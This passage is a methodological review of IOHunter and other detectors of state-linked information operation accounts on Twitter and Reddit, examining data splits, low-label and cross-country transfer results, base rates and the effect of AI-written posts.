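Minici and colleagues split accounts at random, so drivers from the same campaign appear in both the training and test sets. Suppose a team runs 500 accounts that repeat the same slogans and retweet one another. About 300 of them end up in the training set with their labels. A test account from that team may be nearly identical to some of these, and may also be linked to them directly, since the whole graph is present during training. A model can therefore score well by learning one team's slogans and habits.

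That ability is still useful, because a platform that has found part of a campaign will want to find the rest. A random split approximates that task reasonably well if the known accounts are a fair sample of the whole campaign. They may not be, because investigators are likely to find the most conspicuous accounts first. The test also provides little evidence about how well the model would detect a campaign that nobody has discovered yet, and Vargas and colleagues had already found in 2020 that network-based detection got worse on unfamiliar campaigns.

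Splitting the data by time makes detection harder. Luceri and colleagues trained node2vec+RF on accounts active up to a given year and used it to predict which accounts would join an operation later. Precision was nearly perfect, and the F1 score passed 0.70 once the training data reached 2017. Minici and colleagues did not run an equivalent test of IOHunter.

Tian and Rizoiu ran this test on later campaigns by state actors already in the training data. IOHunter's Macro-F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.83, and the fused-network detector's fell from 0.89 to 0.77. IOHunter still scored higher, but accounts in a known actor's next campaign were clearly harder to detect than the remaining accounts in a campaign already used for training.

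## Performance with few labels and in unseen countries

In the main test, IOHunter learned from hundreds or thousands of labelled accounts in the same country it was tested on. A platform facing a new campaign has few labels or none. To study this problem, Minici and colleagues reduced the number of training labels in one experiment and tested IOHunter on a country missing from its training data in another.

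### Training on a fraction of the labels

In the first experiment, Minici and colleagues trained both IOHunter and node2vec+RF on 50, 25, 10, 5, 1 and 0.1 percent of each country's training set. IOHunter scored higher at every level in all six countries. Its lead tended to grow as labels became scarcer, especially in Cuba, Russia, Venezuela and China. With 0.1 percent of the training set, it still had a Macro-F1 of roughly 80 in the UAE, Cuba and Venezuela, although the scores varied more between random seeds.

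One likely reason for the lead is that the random forest needs enough labelled examples to learn how to use node2vec's numbers. IOHunter uses Sentence-BERT, which places similar posts close together before IOHunter is trained on any labels.

The training set holds 60 percent of a country's accounts, so 0.1 percent of it is a handful at most:

| | Training accounts | 0.1% of them | Expected IO drivers in a random 0.1% |
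|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5,545 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Cuba | 11,893 | 11.9 | 0.3 |
| Russia | 400 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Venezuela | 2,988 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Iran | 7,786 | 7.8 | 2.5 |
| China | 13,616 | 13.6 | 0.4 |

A training set can't include 0.4 of a Russian account, so the researchers must have set some minimum number of accounts, but they say only that they downsampled the training set.

A simple random draw looks unlikely in Venezuela too. Three random Venezuelan accounts would include a driver only about 29 percent of the time, and a model trained only on legitimate accounts would normally flag nobody, which scores about 47. Yet IOHunter averaged 94.16 over five seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5, so every run must have worked. Five random draws would all include a driver only about 0.2 percent of the time. Minici and colleagues probably made sure each sample contained both kinds of account,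 or used more than 0.1 percent.

The validation set may also have supplied extra labels. Minici and colleagues describe shrinking the training set but don't say whether they also shrank the validation set. If it stayed at full size, the Cuban model learned from about 12 labelled accounts but used nearly 4,000 more to decide when to stop training, which a platform with only 12 labels couldn't do.

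Real investigations also start from a different kind of sample. A team that has just uncovered part of a campaign might have 12 known drivers and no confirmed legitimate accounts, whereas 12 random accounts from the Cuban data would usually include no drivers. The experiment doesn't show how well IOHunter would do with the team's sample.

### Leaving out one country

For the second experiment, Minici and colleagues pretrained IOHunter on five countries and tested it on the sixth. They then fine-tuned it, which means they continued training on 0.1 percent of the sixth country's training set, and tested it again. For comparison, they trained a third version on that 0.1 percent alone. The Macro-F1 scores were:

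| | UAE | Cuba | Russia | Venezuela | Iran | China | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of local labels only | 85.33 | 83.09 | 66.13 | 94.16 | 67.65 | 53.55 | 75.0 |
| Pretrained on the other five countries | 83.93 | 89.91 | 79.77 | 90.99 | 72.78 | 58.14 | 79.3 |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned on 0.1% | 88.97 | 91.27 | 85.09 | 92.10 | 73.75 | 64.88 | 82.7 |

With all the local training labels, IOHunter averaged 96.4. Pretraining and fine-tuning together added 7.7 points to the average score with almost no local labels, and fine-tuning contributed 3.4 of those points. The combined gain closed about a third of the gap between the scores with almost no local labels and with the full set. The paper reports it as "more than 10%", which is relative to the score of the version without pretraining.

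Pretraining alone beat training on the few local labels in four of the six countries. The largest gain was in Russia, where the local sample was smallest. Elsewhere the differences were often small compared with the variation between seeds. In two-sample t-tests using the published means and standard deviations, pretraining alone clearly helped only in Russia and clearly hurt only in Venezuela. After fine-tuning, the gains were clear in both Russia and China. Pretraining also made the results steadier in Cuba, where the standard deviation fell from 17.3 with local labels alone to 3.1 with pretraining and fine-tuning.

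In Venezuela, the model trained only on local labels still outscored the fine-tuned one, 94.16 to 92.10. Venezuelan drivers may be easy to find from the network, since node pruning scored 95.05 there. If so, a few local examples might be enough, and patterns learned from other countries could lower the score.

China is the clearest failure. The pretrained model scored only 58.14 there, while a detector that flagged nobody would score about 49. The Chinese test set has about 4,540 accounts, of which about 150 are drivers. A detector that caught 30 of those drivers and wrongly flagged 120 legitimate accounts would score about the same as the pretrained model. Minici and colleagues don't report an AUC for this experiment, so it's unclear whether the model ranks Chinese accounts badly or only puts its cut-off in the wrong place, which would be much easier to fix.

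The transfer table includes no other detectors, which makes the results harder to interpret. In the main test, node pruning scored higher in the UAE, Russia, Venezuela and China than the pretrained model does in the transfer test. The comparison isn't quite fair, because node pruning's cut-off was presumably chosen using local labels. But choosing one cut-off should take far fewer labels than training a neural network, so node pruning would have been a useful baseline. Testing a text classifier pretrained on the same five countries would have shown how much the transfer depends on the network of accounts.

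All six datasets contain full histories for drivers but cropped ones for control accounts, so a model that had learned to recognise the cropping could also transfer between countries.

### Transfer in an independent test

Tian and Rizoiu provide the missing comparison with other detectors. They trained on 12 Twitter campaigns and tested on eight others, some of them from state actors that were missing from the training data. One of their baselines, MetaTroll, is a detector designed to adapt to a new campaign from a handful of labels. The Macro-F1 scores were:

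| | Unseen accounts in training campaigns | Unseen actors | Unseen actors, later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOHunter | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Detector based on the fused network | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| MetaTroll | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| BERT text classifier | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

Random guessing would score about 0.5 on these balanced test sets. The BERT text classifier did almost as well as the other models on familiar campaigns, but no better than guessing on unfamiliar actors. The network-based detector kept much more of its accuracy, and IOHunter kept the most. This suggests that IOHunter relies heavily on the network to detect unfamiliar actors, although its text model is different from the BERT classifier.

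Detectors trained only on archived campaigns generally perform poorly on new actors, and one that Tian and Rizoiu built scored 0.62 on them. Their full system scored 0.81, slightly above IOHunter, but the difference is within the variation between seeds.

This test was easier than the six-country one in one respect, because its data was mostly English. The result for unseen actors may rest on few accounts. Only two held-out campaigns came from countries absent from the training data, one from Ghana and Nigeria and one from Saudi Arabia, and together they had 103 accounts.

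Both sets of experiments support the claim that IOHunter transfers usefully when there are almost no labels from the new country. They don't show that it would detect accounts reliably in every new country, given the Chinese result and the drop from 0.92 to 0.79 on unseen actors. Minici and colleagues also left out countries without regard to dates, so the pretraining data could include campaigns that ran later than the one in the test. A platform can learn only from past campaigns, and IOHunter's score fell further, to 0.72, when the unseen actors' accounts also came from a later period.

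All of Minici and colleagues' data come from Twitter, although their conclusion describes IOHunter as designed for detection "across various social media platforms". Two of the five behavioural traces are forms of retweeting, which other platforms may not offer or may record differently. A direct test would resemble the one in *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (2026), which uses scores fitted on Twitter, with no Reddit labels in training, to rank accounts from Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) against ordinary accounts on Reddit.

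### Later detectors

Four other detectors from 2025 and 2026 address parts of the same problem. Their main comparisons don't include IOHunter, and their data and test procedures differ, so their scores can't show which detector is best.

Saeed, King and Huang (2025) built ALETHEIA, the model most similar to IOHunter, on GraphSAGE and tested it on Reddit and X. Its networks link accounts that interact, for example by replying to each other, rather than accounts that behave alike. On a Russian campaign on Reddit, it had an F1 of 94.4 percent with network features alone and 96.4 percent with text embeddings added. On five X campaigns, its F1 averaged 97.9 percent without text.

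The Reddit result suggests that combining a GNN with text can work on a second platform, but Saeed and colleagues trained and tested a separate model for each campaign. The X scores warrant more caution because the researchers had posts only from the drivers. An ordinary account could enter the network only if a driver had replied to it, retweeted it or mentioned it, so the direction of an account's links may reveal its label.

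*Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) classifies 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts linked to the IRA, by their sequences of actions (starting a thread, commenting on one, replying to someone or waiting) rather than by what they write. Its behavioural classifier had a median Macro-F1 of 94.9 percent, compared with 91.2 percent for one that used text embeddings. The difference was much larger for accounts with little history. After three actions, the best behavioural classifier scored 91.4 percent and the text classifier 74.2 percent. One reason is that the IRA accounts often began by starting several threads in a row, while ordinary newcomers tended to reply in existing ones.

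Schneider and colleagues also shortened the ordinary users' histories to match the length of those of the IRA accounts. Doing the same would have made IOHunter's results easier to trust. But they trained their classifier on labelled IRA accounts and tested whether it could find others from the same operation, so they didn't test whether it transfers to a new actor.

*Bridging the Narrative Divide* also deals with short histories. Its topic-based method came within 5 percent of its best AUC using only 5 to 10 percent of each account's posts. The experiment reduced the number of posts and not the number of labels, and it trained and tested within one Iranian and one Chinese campaign. (The paper gives two Macro-F1 scores for the Chinese campaign, 0.85 in the text and 0.83 in the results table.)

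In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns*, Liu, Halder and colleagues (2026) present TENSOR, a method designed to work without labels. They assume that drivers are rare and post at unusual times. A statistical model learns the typical timing of posts from every account's history and gives high scores to accounts whose timing is improbable. A large language model then uses each account's timeline to assess whether the account belongs to an operation, and TENSOR raises or lowers the timing score accordingly.

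On five campaigns from the collection that IOHunter's data came from, TENSOR had an average AUC of 0.88 and an average F1 of 0.68. AUC needs no cut-off, but F1 does, and Liu and colleagues chose it using labelled validation accounts. Timing accounted for most of this performance. On the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare classes, random scores averaged 0.23, the language model alone 0.29, timing alone 0.65 and the two together 0.72. Some of the timing signal may come from how the data was collected, since drivers averaged 410 posts and control accounts averaged 65, even after the researchers capped drivers at 100 posts a day.

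IOHunter scored 89.91 in Cuba without any Cuban training labels, and 0.79 on unseen actors in Tian and Rizoiu's test. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far when they justify the unsupervised approach by arguing that supervised detectors "cannot detect new, unseen IOs". A fairer argument for TENSOR is that supervised detectors transfer unevenly, and a platform can't know in advance whether a new campaign will resemble the Cuban case or the Chinese one.

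### Rare drivers and old campaigns

Drivers would make up a much smaller share of accounts on a real platform than in IOHunter's six networks, where they range from 2.3 to 38.4 percent, so even a detector that transferred well could flag mostly legitimate accounts. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, 1,000 of them drivers, and a detector catches 90 percent of the drivers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other accounts. It would flag 900 drivers and 9,990 legitimate accounts, so only about 8 percent of the flagged accounts would be drivers. For half of them to be drivers, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent.

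IOHunter might achieve that under the best conditions. After training on all the Cuban labels, it made about four errors on the Cuban test set. If two were false alarms, about two thirds of the accounts it flagged on the million-account platform would be drivers at the same error rates. With the error rates in the Chinese example above, the share would be below 1 percent. A platform could therefore trust the flags least in countries where it has no labels. Investigators could still use those flags as leads, but suspending the accounts automatically would mostly punish innocent people.

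Another limitation is that the campaigns in IOHunter's data appear to have ended by 2020, before operators could use language models to write convincing propaganda cheaply. Schneider and colleagues argue that such models make content-based detection increasingly brittle.

AI-written posts could affect both places where IOHunter uses text. The text similarity trace links accounts with similar wording, which is most useful when a team copies and pastes. Sentence-BERT should still recognise simple paraphrases as similar, so rewording one message 500 times might not hide much. It would matter more if 500 accounts each had a consistent personality and posted mostly about their own interests, because averaging each account's posts would dilute the propaganda. Ordinary people now use the same language models, which could make legitimate accounts sound more alike and add misleading links to the network.

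The other traces depend less on wording. A campaign that wants to promote a website or a politician still has to share the links or retweet the posts, whoever writes the text. IOHunter may therefore lose less accuracy than a pure text classifier, but nobody has tested it on a labelled set of AI-written campaigns. Schneider and colleagues' behavioural results don't answer this either, because their Reddit data ends in 2018. Twitter's archive is no longer public, so outside researchers would also struggle to collect the recent examples needed to retrain these detectors.
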